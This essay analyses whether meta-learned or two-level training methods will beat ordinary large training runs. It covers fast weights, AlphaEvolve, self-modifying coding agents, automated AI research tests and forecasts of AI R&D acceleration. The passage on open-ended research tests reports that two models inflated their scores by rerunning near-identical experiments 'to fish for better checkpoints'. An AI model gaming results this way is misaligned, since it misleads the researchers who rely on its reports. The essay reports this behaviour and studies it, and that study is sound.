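|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights | DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention, test-time training | One input | Yes, as delta-rule layers |
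| Lasting changes during use | SEAL | Until later training overwrites it | No public example |
| Changes to the network's own learning process | Self-referential matrix, Hope | Usually one input or episode | No public example |

Fast weights make up a tiny part of these models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the memory in Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet as a 128×128 matrix. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 64 of these matrices in each of 45 layers, for a total of about 47 million fast weights, or one for every 8,400 weights that stay fixed during use.

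Agents that rewrite their own program code are different again, because the underlying model's weights can stay the same.

### Why they still need an ordinary training run

An untrained network of this kind would make useless changes to itself, just as DiscoRL's untrained meta-network set useless targets, so it needs an outer loop to learn which changes help. In Hope, gradient descent on up to 100 billion tokens trains the starting state of every memory. VisionHOPE depends on its starting state even more directly, because its update multiplies the existing memory and a memory that began at zero would stay at zero.

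Tandon and colleagues tested how much the outer loop contributes, using a small Transformer with its attention layers removed. When they trained the model normally and then let it update its weights while processing text, it did only slightly better than with no updates. When they used the outer loop to prepare the starting weights for those updates, it did almost as well as a model with full attention. The inner loop was the same in both cases. MAML's inner loop had contributed little on familiar image tasks, but in this model the changing weights were the only memory of earlier text.

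The outer loop also limits how a network can safely change itself. In the game experiments, Irie and colleagues sent gradients back through only 50 steps at a time, although the weight changes built up over whole episodes. They caution that, over long periods, a network's self-modifications might stop serving its training objective.

The outer training run is less of a burden for fast-weight networks than it was for VeLO, because ordinary language-model training also meta-trains the fast weights, much as it produces in-context learning. This helps explain why delta-rule layers reached models with trillions of weights while learned optimizers did not.

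## Language models that search for better training methods

A language model can take over the part of the outer loop that decides what to try next. It reads the best methods found so far and their scores, then writes a new one as code. The inner loop doesn't change, because someone still has to run the new method to find out how well it works.

A language model has learned from decades of published research, so more of its proposals should work. If a proposal improves on the current best with probability $p$, the search needs about $1/p$ proposals for each improvement. If writing a proposal costs $m$ and testing it costs $c$, the average cost of an improvement is

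$$\frac{m+c}{p}$$

Random changes cost almost nothing to write but rarely help. Suppose a random change succeeds once in 10,000 tries and a language model's change once in 100. Using the language model is then cheaper per success unless writing each change costs more than 99 times as much as testing it. When the test is a substantial training run, writing the change costs far less than testing it.

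### Searches with random changes

*AutoML-Zero* (2020), from Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, used as little human knowledge as possible. Each candidate program had three parts, all initially empty, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from errors. The outer loop copied a good program and randomly inserted, deleted or altered an instruction, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. The search rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, then added refinements that people already used, such as averaging the weights over the run.

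Real and colleagues estimated that even on simple tasks, as few as one in 10¹² programs in this search space might be acceptable. The search was possible only because the inner runs were so small that one processor core could test thousands of programs per second.

For Lion (2023), Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google started the search from the code of AdamW. They made random changes to it, tested the results on small models and moved the best ones to larger models. The work took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of VeLO's chip time. The researchers then simplified the winning program by hand to

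$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\big(\mathrm{sign}(0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t) + \lambda w_t\big)$$

where $m$ is a running average of past gradients. The sign function keeps only the direction of each weight's update, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by the same amount. Lion stores one running average per weight, compared with Adam's two. Chen and colleagues reported that it cut the compute for pretraining some image models by up to five times. But Wen and colleagues later found no such advantage on language models when they tuned AdamW properly.

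### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models make the changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a 2026 paper, sets out the procedure:

1. A person supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program.
2. AlphaEvolve selects earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
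3. A Gemini model writes a change. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The best programs go into the database. AlphaEvolve deliberately keeps some variety there, so that one early success doesn't displace every other approach.

Gemini's weights stay fixed during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, also from 2026, contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which trains its language model on the problem as it searches.

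Better proposals seem to reduce the number of tries needed. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor at DeepMind, typically needed millions from a weaker language model.

AlphaEvolve's best-known improvements are to Google's own computing. It sped up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip, by 23%. The kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training, and speeding it up cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google schedules work in its data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

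These savings are valuable at Google's scale. On a run the size of Grok 4's, a 1% saving would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 16 times GPT-3's training compute. But a 1% saving is a compute multiplier of only 1.01, and the same kernel can't yield much more. If a 23% speedup saved 1% of total training time, the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of that time.

The evaluator could score a kernel by timing it and checking its output, without training a model, so each test was fast and reliable. A faster kernel also does the same calculation, so the gain almost certainly carries over to a full training run. VeLO's outer loop had neither advantage. However, a faster kernel doesn't help a model learn more from its data.

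AlphaEvolve has also improved an actual inner loop. Google DeepMind gave it a basic program that used gradient descent to search for ways of multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote the optimizer, the starting weights and the loss function. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The two-level training succeeded, but each inner run solved a small mathematical problem whose answer could be checked exactly.

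Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve. According to daily.dev's summary of a later DeepMind update, one customer, the payments company Klarna, doubled the training speed of a transformer. Such a large gain probably depends on the starting point, since most companies have spent far less effort than Google optimizing their training code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it, whereas the coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves its own program. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine was a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

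The search began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. At each step the outer loop chose an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had produced few descendants. That agent examined the logs of its attempts at coding problems, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code, even when it scored worse than its parent.

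After 80 such steps, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agent also helped it improve itself. It also did better than a version that always built on the latest agent.

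The starting agent was weak, however. Anthropic had reported 49% on SWE-bench in October 2024 for the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a simple agent with the same kinds of tools. The two tests may not have covered the same problems, but the search appears to have produced an agent that performed about as well as one people had designed by hand.

The underlying model and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but they left this for future work because of the compute required. The search therefore never included model training, the step that makes two-level training so compute-intensive.

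### ASI-Arch

In *ASI-Arch* (2025), from Yixiu Liu and colleagues, language-model agents proposed new kinds of linear attention, wrote the code, trained a small model with each design and analysed the results. Starting from DeltaNet, they ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 designs that the researchers call state of the art. Zoph and Le's earlier search trained 12,800 networks, though for a different problem.

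Most experiments used very small models, with about 20 million weights. The finalists had about 340 million and were trained on 15 billion tokens. Training one finalist took roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The speedup from new optimizers fell from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew to 1.2 billion weights, so an advantage at 340 million weights is weak evidence of an advantage in a frontier training run. Large released models with delta-rule layers instead use human-designed ones, either Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention.

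Liu and colleagues also reported that the number of successful designs grew steadily with the compute used, and presented this as a scaling law for scientific discovery. But in that total, a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. A search could keep producing designs that narrowly beat the baseline without ever finding one that substantially reduces the compute needed for training.

### The 2026 successors

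Several newer systems extend the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) continued the work on self-improving coding agents.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, from May 2026, cites five other successors to AlphaEvolve from February and March alone. Two of them, K-Search and KernelFoundry, search for faster GPU kernels, which a program can score without training a model.

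*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects that use agents to improve model training. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small transformer and keeps the changes that help. Karpathy found that the gains were real but came from modest changes, such as adjusting AdamW's constants. Prime Intellect's agents beat a human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. OpenAI also said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

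Larger tests are planned. OpenRSI, a project to measure how well agents can improve the development of AI models, has designed a pretraining task that uses 18,432 Nvidia H100 chip-hours per run. At full speed, the chips could perform about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP in that time, a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. The task's largest model has 2.5 billion weights, so even this run would be far smaller than a frontier run.

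### Tests of open-ended research

In all these searches, people chose the problem and how to score solutions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents can come up with a substantial new method themselves. They gave two models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a training method that beat a strong baseline.

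GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. It also slowed training considerably, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. According to the full Epoch AI report, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An outer loop is especially vulnerable to this, because it keeps whatever scores best. Unless someone independently replicates the winning runs, the loop will accumulate lucky results as well as real improvements.

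The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the best score in the study by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. The difficulty therefore lay in implementing a good idea as well as in having one.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the whole research process. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional GPU time. One question was about the personalities of language models, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a tabular model such as TabPFN has learned from. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers.

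They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults and run hundreds of experiments without help, and their initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents dropped promising ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

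A repeat of the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures. But two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The exact scores should therefore be treated with caution, though the agents' own automated reviewers never accepted the papers either.

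### Faster progress at Anthropic

Evidence from inside Anthropic looks very different. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

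The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4 times. METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The public case therefore depends heavily on benchmark scores.

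Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so it is hard to know how an outside expert would classify the same work.

The company also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The argument depends on a line of code being worth as much as before, and a model that writes long-winded code would make the increase in output look larger than it is.

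### How both findings can hold

METR measured how fast people and AI improve models together, while Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. tested what AI can do alone. At Anthropic, a researcher can choose a promising question, leave the programming and experiments to Claude, and stop the work if it goes wrong. In the research tests, the agents made poor decisions about which questions to pursue and when to stop, but they did well at writing code and running experiments, which still take up much of a researcher's time.

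The studies also used different models. Anthropic's staff have more capable models than the public does, and METR's data included those models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that scores from released models alone could fit a steady pace with one jump, but that including unreleased models makes the acceleration clearer. Kirgis and colleagues add that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its 2% may understate the abilities of the models available to the company's researchers.

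Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the researchers on the Kirgis study, make a related distinction in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect rapid progress where a computer can check the result, as with faster code, but think this won't be enough for explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, which limits how much one gains by speeding up only part of a process. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

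$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Even if AI did its share $f$ of the work instantly, the speedup could not exceed $1/(1-f)$. For example, if AI instantly did only the 26% of work that Claude leads, research would become at most 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger speedup would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

How large the speedup has to be is less obvious than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separates progress into growth in training compute, $g_C$, and growth in compute multipliers from better methods, $g_M$. If total progress doubles and compute keeps growing at the same rate, progress in methods has to speed up by a factor of

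$$\frac{2(g_C+g_M)-g_C}{g_M} = 2+\frac{g_C}{g_M}$$

This factor is 3 if compute and methods had been contributing equally. Developing better methods takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these two inputs matter about equally, in which case labour must speed up by the square of the factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easier improvements have already been made.

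Together with Amdahl's law, this estimate limits the share of research time that can go to work AI doesn't speed up. For labour to become 4 times as productive, such work can take up at most a quarter of researchers' original time, and for 9 times, at most a ninth. Shares that small are hard to believe if choosing good questions and recognizing dead ends take up much of a researcher's day and AI helps with neither. If the acceleration is 1.4 times, then by the same calculation labour has to become only about 3 times as productive, which leaves nearly a third of the time for such work.

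The two sets of findings are therefore easiest to reconcile if the true acceleration is towards the lower end of METR's range, or if Anthropic's unreleased models are already useful for research judgment. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that released models were improving quickly and their abilities were getting harder to measure, so the failures of models from the middle of the year may soon not apply to their successors.

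## What the cases share and how much they tell a forecaster

None of the seven lines of work has replaced the single large training run, though several have produced something people use. The table lists one system from each line. The scale column gives the largest increase in scale from meta-training to testing at which the system still did well.

| System | Outer cost | Inner run | Scale | Strongest baseline | Use in late 2026 |
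|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | 200 to 200,000 steps | From mostly under 25 million weights to about 500 million | Well-chosen Adam: no consistent advantage | Research baseline |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 100 to 2,000 steps | A million times, to 1.3 billion weights | Muon: tie | Research |
| NASNet (architecture search) | 2,000 GPU-days | One short training run | From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet | Random search: about a point behind | Search now mainly speeds up trained models |
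| TabPFN (few-shot learning) | Two weeks on eight GPUs | One pass over a table | Five times as many rows | Tuned boosted trees: behind | Released product |
| DiscoRL | 61,440 TPU chip-hours | 20 updates at a time | To unfamiliar games and larger agents | MuZero: behind on Atari | Small independent tests |
| Hope (self-modification) | One run on 100 billion tokens | One text | Untested above 1.3 billion weights | Titans: 1.2 points behind | Only simpler delta-rule layers |
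| AlphaEvolve (language-model search) | Thousands of sampled programs | One timed test of a kernel | To full Gemini training runs | Google's own kernel: 23% speedup | Google's systems and paying customers |

### Constrained rules and free-form rules

Small rules with a lot of built-in structure have mostly transferred further than large free-form ones. The clearest contrast is between VeLO and Celo2, and Moudgil and colleagues saw the same tendency when varying Celo2's design. On a language model with 30 million weights, a network that chose only the direction of each update reached a loss of 3.81. The loss rose to 3.90 when the network also chose the size of each weight's change. Widening the direction-only network's layers from 8 units to 32 raised its loss to 3.87.

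Reinforcement learning has a similar example. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) observed that searches for new algorithms with minimal built-in structure had not succeeded. They meta-learned a single function inside a family of rules that includes PPO. They then studied what the function did and wrote an ordinary formula based on it. The formula performed very well in a physics simulator.

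DiscoRL and TabPFN are exceptions. DiscoRL's rule has more freedom than LPG's and transfers better, and TabPFN's network learned its whole procedure for making predictions from a table. Both trained on tasks similar to the ones people later gave them. Freedom seems to do most harm when the real tasks are much larger or longer than anything in meta-training, because the rule then has to extrapolate quantities that a person could have fixed. Constraints also have drawbacks, such as the step-size search that Celo2 requires.

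### Short runs and plentiful tasks

Outer loops have done best when each inner run was short and new tasks were easy to make. TabPFN had both advantages, and fast-weight layers do too, since any text can serve as a task. AlphaEvolve had quick tests but needed only one task, because the goal was the faster kernel itself.

DiscoRL fits the pattern less well. Gaspard notes that its agents trained for between 20 million and 200 million steps. To handle such long training, the outer loop processed 20 updates at a time. But games could supply as much experience as DeepMind had the compute to generate.

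A large supply of tasks is not enough if they are the wrong tasks. Gaspard could generate random games without limit and meta-trained a rule on 16 of them. On four random games kept out of meta-training, agents using the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, but DQN beat them on all six familiar tasks. The random games all lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, while an Atari game can run for 27,000 decisions with long stretches between rewards. Gaspard names both this mismatch and too little meta-training as possible causes, and a single small experiment can't separate them.

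### Gains that shrank

VeLO, architecture search, MAML and Lion all looked better in their first papers than in later comparisons. Much of each lead disappeared when other researchers tuned the ordinary method properly or tried random choices. In Luo's Catch test, one detail of the comparison, the handling of stored experience, reversed the result. Disco103 first led DQN by 0.52 on a normalized measure of recovery. It trailed by 0.09 with equal stores of experience, and by 0.32 when Luo cleared the stored experience at the moment of the change.

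This history is a reason to discount new results until someone else has checked them. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to evolve variants of SAC, a hand-designed reinforcement learning rule, and reports a median improvement of 39.8% across 17 tasks. The baseline is the team's own version of SAC. One task improved by 0.9% and another 363-fold, but the 363-fold gain compares a baseline score of 5 with an evolved score of 1,825 that has a standard deviation of 1,875. Some of the 17 gains may well be real, but nobody can yet tell how many would remain against a better-tuned SAC.

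The gains from TabPFN and NVIDIA's Puzzle held up better, and both research teams had tested against strong or random alternatives from the start.

### Success under another name

Ideas from two-level training have often entered ordinary training without keeping their name. GPT-3 learned to learn from examples without an explicit outer loop. Kimi K3 uses fast weights, but its developers call them attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 used the squared activation that an automated search had found for Primer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Jet-Nemotron alongside hand-designed hybrids such as Griffin and Samba. Lu and colleagues' formula is the most literal case, because anyone can use it without running an outer loop.

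TabPFN is still called meta-learning, perhaps because ordinary training had no equivalent for tables. Among the other cases, a forecaster who counts only systems still called meta-learning will count too few successes. But counting every idea absorbed into other methods would give too many, because the delta rule, for example, dates from 1960, and human researchers made the refinements that brought it into large models.

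### Which reference class to use

A reference class is a set of past cases whose success rate serves as the starting point for a forecast. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough way to use one. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, it puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If success means displacing ordinary training at the frontier, none of the 7 cases succeeded, and the estimate is 1/9, or 11%. If success means producing a better learner than specialists had designed for some established kind of task, TabPFN and DiscoRL qualify, and the estimate is 3/9, or 33%. A forecaster could instead use the class of hand-designed components that machine learning eventually replaced, such as the features in old computer vision systems. That class has a 100% success rate, but only because it leaves out components that haven't been replaced.

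The 11% class fits the question of a forecast about frontier training, but none of its members had anything like a frontier budget. The 11% is best read as the chance that one more attempt of about the same size would succeed. Even that estimate is shaky, because the seven cases are not independent. Google built five of the systems in the table, and several of them faced the same obstacles, such as inner runs that took a lot of compute.

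### What gets published and what doesn't

Researchers mostly publish methods that worked, so the record probably makes two-level training look better than it is. This problem was especially bad in architecture search. Li and Talwalkar found in 2019 that most published results in the field could not be reproduced exactly, because papers left out the search code, the random seeds or details of the tuning.

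Readers added to the bias. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) examines how later papers cited a study by Xie and colleagues, in which randomly wired networks matched the best designs found by architecture search. That result should have raised doubts about search. Yet of the citing papers counted, more than 75% cited the study as an example of architecture search working, and more than 25% called it a state-of-the-art method.

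On the other hand, the record may omit successes at frontier developers, which publish little about their training methods. A learned component that saved 10% of the compute could be in use today without any outsider knowing. A method that cut compute tenfold would be harder to hide, since it should produce an unexplained lead over competitors with similar budgets. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to suspect modest successes than a large one.

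### Neural networks before 2012

The strongest reason to give these failures limited weight is that a method's failure at one level of compute is weak evidence of how it would do at another. A forecaster in 2010 could have pointed to many years in which neural networks lost to hand-designed features at recognizing objects in photographs. In 2012 a network trained on two graphics cards won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The basic training method was decades old, and the improvement came from faster chips and a much larger dataset.

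VeLO's meta-training was the largest in the table. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that it used about ten times GPT-3's compute, and even by that estimate Grok 4's run used about 160 times as much as VeLO's. If we count only the operations that VeLO's chips actually performed, the ratio is at least 1,700. Nobody has published a meta-training attempt that used an amount of compute between VeLO's and Grok 4's.

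The comparison with 2012 has two weaknesses. Hand-designed features gained little from extra compute, so neural networks could overtake them simply by growing, but two-level training competes with a method that also improves with more compute. People also remember neural networks because they won. Many other methods that failed on small computers also failed on large ones, and people rarely cite those as examples.

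Trends are more informative than a count of failures, but the published ones conflict. ELO's version of Celo2 lost its lead over Muon as models grew, and the lead of other new optimizers over AdamW shrank. Hope's lead was greater at the larger of its two sizes. On their project page, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report that DiscoRL's discovery process improved with more experience and with more numerous, varied and complex environments. The case for waiting for more compute is therefore stronger for reinforcement learning rules than for language-model optimizers.

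### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) made the fullest case for two-level training, proposing AI-generating algorithms that would learn their own architectures, learning rules and training environments. Clune thought these algorithms were more likely than hand-built systems to reach general AI first, but was highly uncertain about this and expected hand-built systems to be ahead in the near to middle term.

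The near-term forecast was right, although not quite for Clune's reasons. Clune pictured the manual route as engineers perfecting dozens of building blocks and then combining them in something like an Apollo programme. Language-model developers used a few of the blocks on Clune's list, such as attention and Adam, and left much of the rest to one very large training run. Clune had also described networks that carry out a learning algorithm in their activations while their weights stay fixed. GPT-3 does something like this, but it was trained without the explicit outer loop that Clune had in mind.

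Clune's forecast has done worse on architecture search. He expected search to replace hand design "in the years and decades to come", partly because searched networks held the records on popular image tests. Later that year, Yang and colleagues showed how close random designs from such search spaces could come to searched ones. Seven years on, people still design the main architectures of large language models. The forecast is behind, but it isn't yet wrong because Clune allowed decades.

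Clune also called automatic generation of training environments the least studied part of the programme and expected the most important discoveries there. TabPFN partly supports this expectation, because its generator of artificial tables was central to its success. However, people wrote that generator, whereas Clune wanted such generators to be learned.

Metz and colleagues, who built VeLO, made a bolder forecast in 2022. They wrote that, as compute and data grew, "meta-learned algorithms will replace all of these hand-designed components", including loss functions and training curricula. They acknowledged that learning an update rule had taken around 100 million times as much compute as most supervised learning tasks. Four years later, there is no public evidence that a frontier developer has replaced any of the components they listed with a meta-learned one. The best-known recent change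 of optimizer, from AdamW to Muon, replaced one hand-designed rule with another. Automation has instead come through language models that write code, which they did not mention. They gave no date, so their forecast can't strictly be proved wrong, but a reader who acted on it in 2022 would have done badly so far.

Oh and colleagues at DeepMind are more cautious about DiscoRL and say only that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in the future. A year is too short to judge that prediction.

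### Why both sides cite Sutton

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that building researchers' knowledge into AI systems helps for a while, but general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake those systems. This has held up very well as a forecast. Models trained on next-token prediction with enormous compute later beat specialized language systems at most of their tasks.

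Advocates of two-level training and of large, ordinary training runs both claim support from Sutton's bitter lesson. Clune cites Sutton in favour of AI-generating algorithms, arguing that they could use almost any amount of compute. The blog post *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* links to articles that present GPT-4 and Grok 3, both products of large, ordinary training runs, as wins for the same lesson. Sutton writes that people should build in only "meta-methods" that can find complexity for themselves. Someone who favours two-level training will take that to mean an outer loop, but gradient descent on a large network fits the description just as well.

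Sutton's later view also leaves the question open. Luo says Sutton and David Silver, who co-authored DiscoRL, warn that imitating human text can't replace learning from open-ended experience. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they think the necessary compute, simulations and reinforcement learning algorithms already exist. If so, better experience matters more than a better learning rule.

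Sutton's bitter lesson predicts that methods that use compute well will beat methods that rely on human knowledge. When two methods both use a great deal of compute, the choice between them depends on which gets more from each FLOP, and none of Sutton's historical examples involves such a choice. VeLO and Celo2 are also a reason not to apply the lesson mechanically. Celo2 used far less compute in meta-training and far more human knowledge than VeLO, and it transferred better.

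### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much the record should move a forecast. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that within ten years an explicit outer loop will produce a better frontier model than a single run with the same total compute. Let $E$ be the record so far, including the successes of TabPFN and DiscoRL as well as the lack of any frontier result. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

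All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gave $H$ a probability of 20% before looking at the record, which is odds of 1 to 4. If $H$ is false, a record like this one is very likely, say 90%. If $H$ is true, it is still fairly likely, say 60%, because the winning method might need more compute than anyone has yet tried. The record therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, which lowers them to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%.

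The answer depends heavily on the 60%. Someone who thinks a winning method would have shown clear signs of success by VeLO's scale might use 20% instead and get an answer of about 5%. People had the same disagreement over neural networks before 2012.

Multiplying the odds by two thirds for each of the seven cases, which would lower the probability to 1.4%, is a mistake because it treats the cases as independent. If they all fell short partly because compute was scarce, each disappointment after the first few adds little new evidence.

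A trend at larger scale would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a learned optimizer's lead over a well-tuned Muon grew steadily from 1 billion weights to 100 billion, and that this result is five times as likely if $H$ is true as if it is false. The odds of $H$ would rise from 1:6 to 5:6, and its probability from 14% to 45%.

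## Compute and data conditions for two-level training to win

Any compute that a developer spends on an outer loop could have gone into a larger final run. Suppose the total budget is $C$ and the search for a better method takes a fraction $f$ of it, which leaves $(1-f)C$ for the final run. If the new method has a compute multiplier of $m$, the final run does as well as an ordinary run with $m(1-f)C$. The search therefore pays when

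$$m(1-f)>1$$

A search that takes a tenth of the budget needs a multiplier above 1.11, and one that takes half needs a multiplier above 2.

What counts here is the multiplier in the final run, but developers usually have to estimate it from smaller trial runs. Suppose the search consists of $N$ trials, each using a fraction $s$ of the final run's compute. Together they use $Ns$ times as much as the final run, so without the search an ordinary run could have been $1+Ns$ times as large. The condition becomes

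$$m>1+Ns$$

The table shows what this means for a search with 100 trials.

| Compute per trial, relative to the final run | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 1.01 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1/10 | 11 |
| Same as the final run | 101 |

If small runs don't help predict the results of large ones, every trial has to be full-sized, and the search saves compute only if $m$ exceeds $N+1$. (A developer who uses the best trial as the finished model needs one fewer run, so the threshold falls to $N$.) The multiplier for Primer, the best result of architecture search on language models, was about 3. At that multiplier, a search with 100 trials saves compute only if each trial uses less than 2% of the final run's compute.

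Partial transfer can also turn an apparent gain into a loss. In Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, the best speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion weights. If a developer had used a tenth of its compute budget to find such an optimizer, the small-model results would have led it to expect the remaining nine-tenths to be worth 1.26 times the original budget. At the larger size, it would have got 0.99 times.

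### VeLO and Celo2 against the largest runs

Many important models take much less compute to train than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter there notes that "most" leaves room for larger runs behind Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable.

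Even the highest estimate of VeLO's training compute, ten times that of GPT-3, is small compared with these runs. The table compares it with the compute used to train Celo2 with ELO, which took less than seven GPU-hours. A GPU capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could perform at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time.

| | VeLO | Celo2 with ELO |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
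| Share of a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.6% | 0.000005% |
| Multiplier needed | 1.006 | 1.00000005 |
| Share of a budget of 10²⁶ | 3.1% | 0.000025% |
| Multiplier needed | 1.03 | 1.00000025 |
| Result in the largest test | Worse than untuned Adafactor at 8 billion weights | Worse than Muon at 1.3 billion weights |

Both optimizers fell short because their multipliers were below 1 in their largest tests, not because meta-training used too much compute. With a multiplier below 1, no value of $f$ makes the search worthwhile. If VeLO had kept a multiplier of just 1.1 at the frontier, a developer with Grok 4's compute budget could have used up to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on meta-training and still saved compute overall. That is about 15 times the highest estimate of what Google used.

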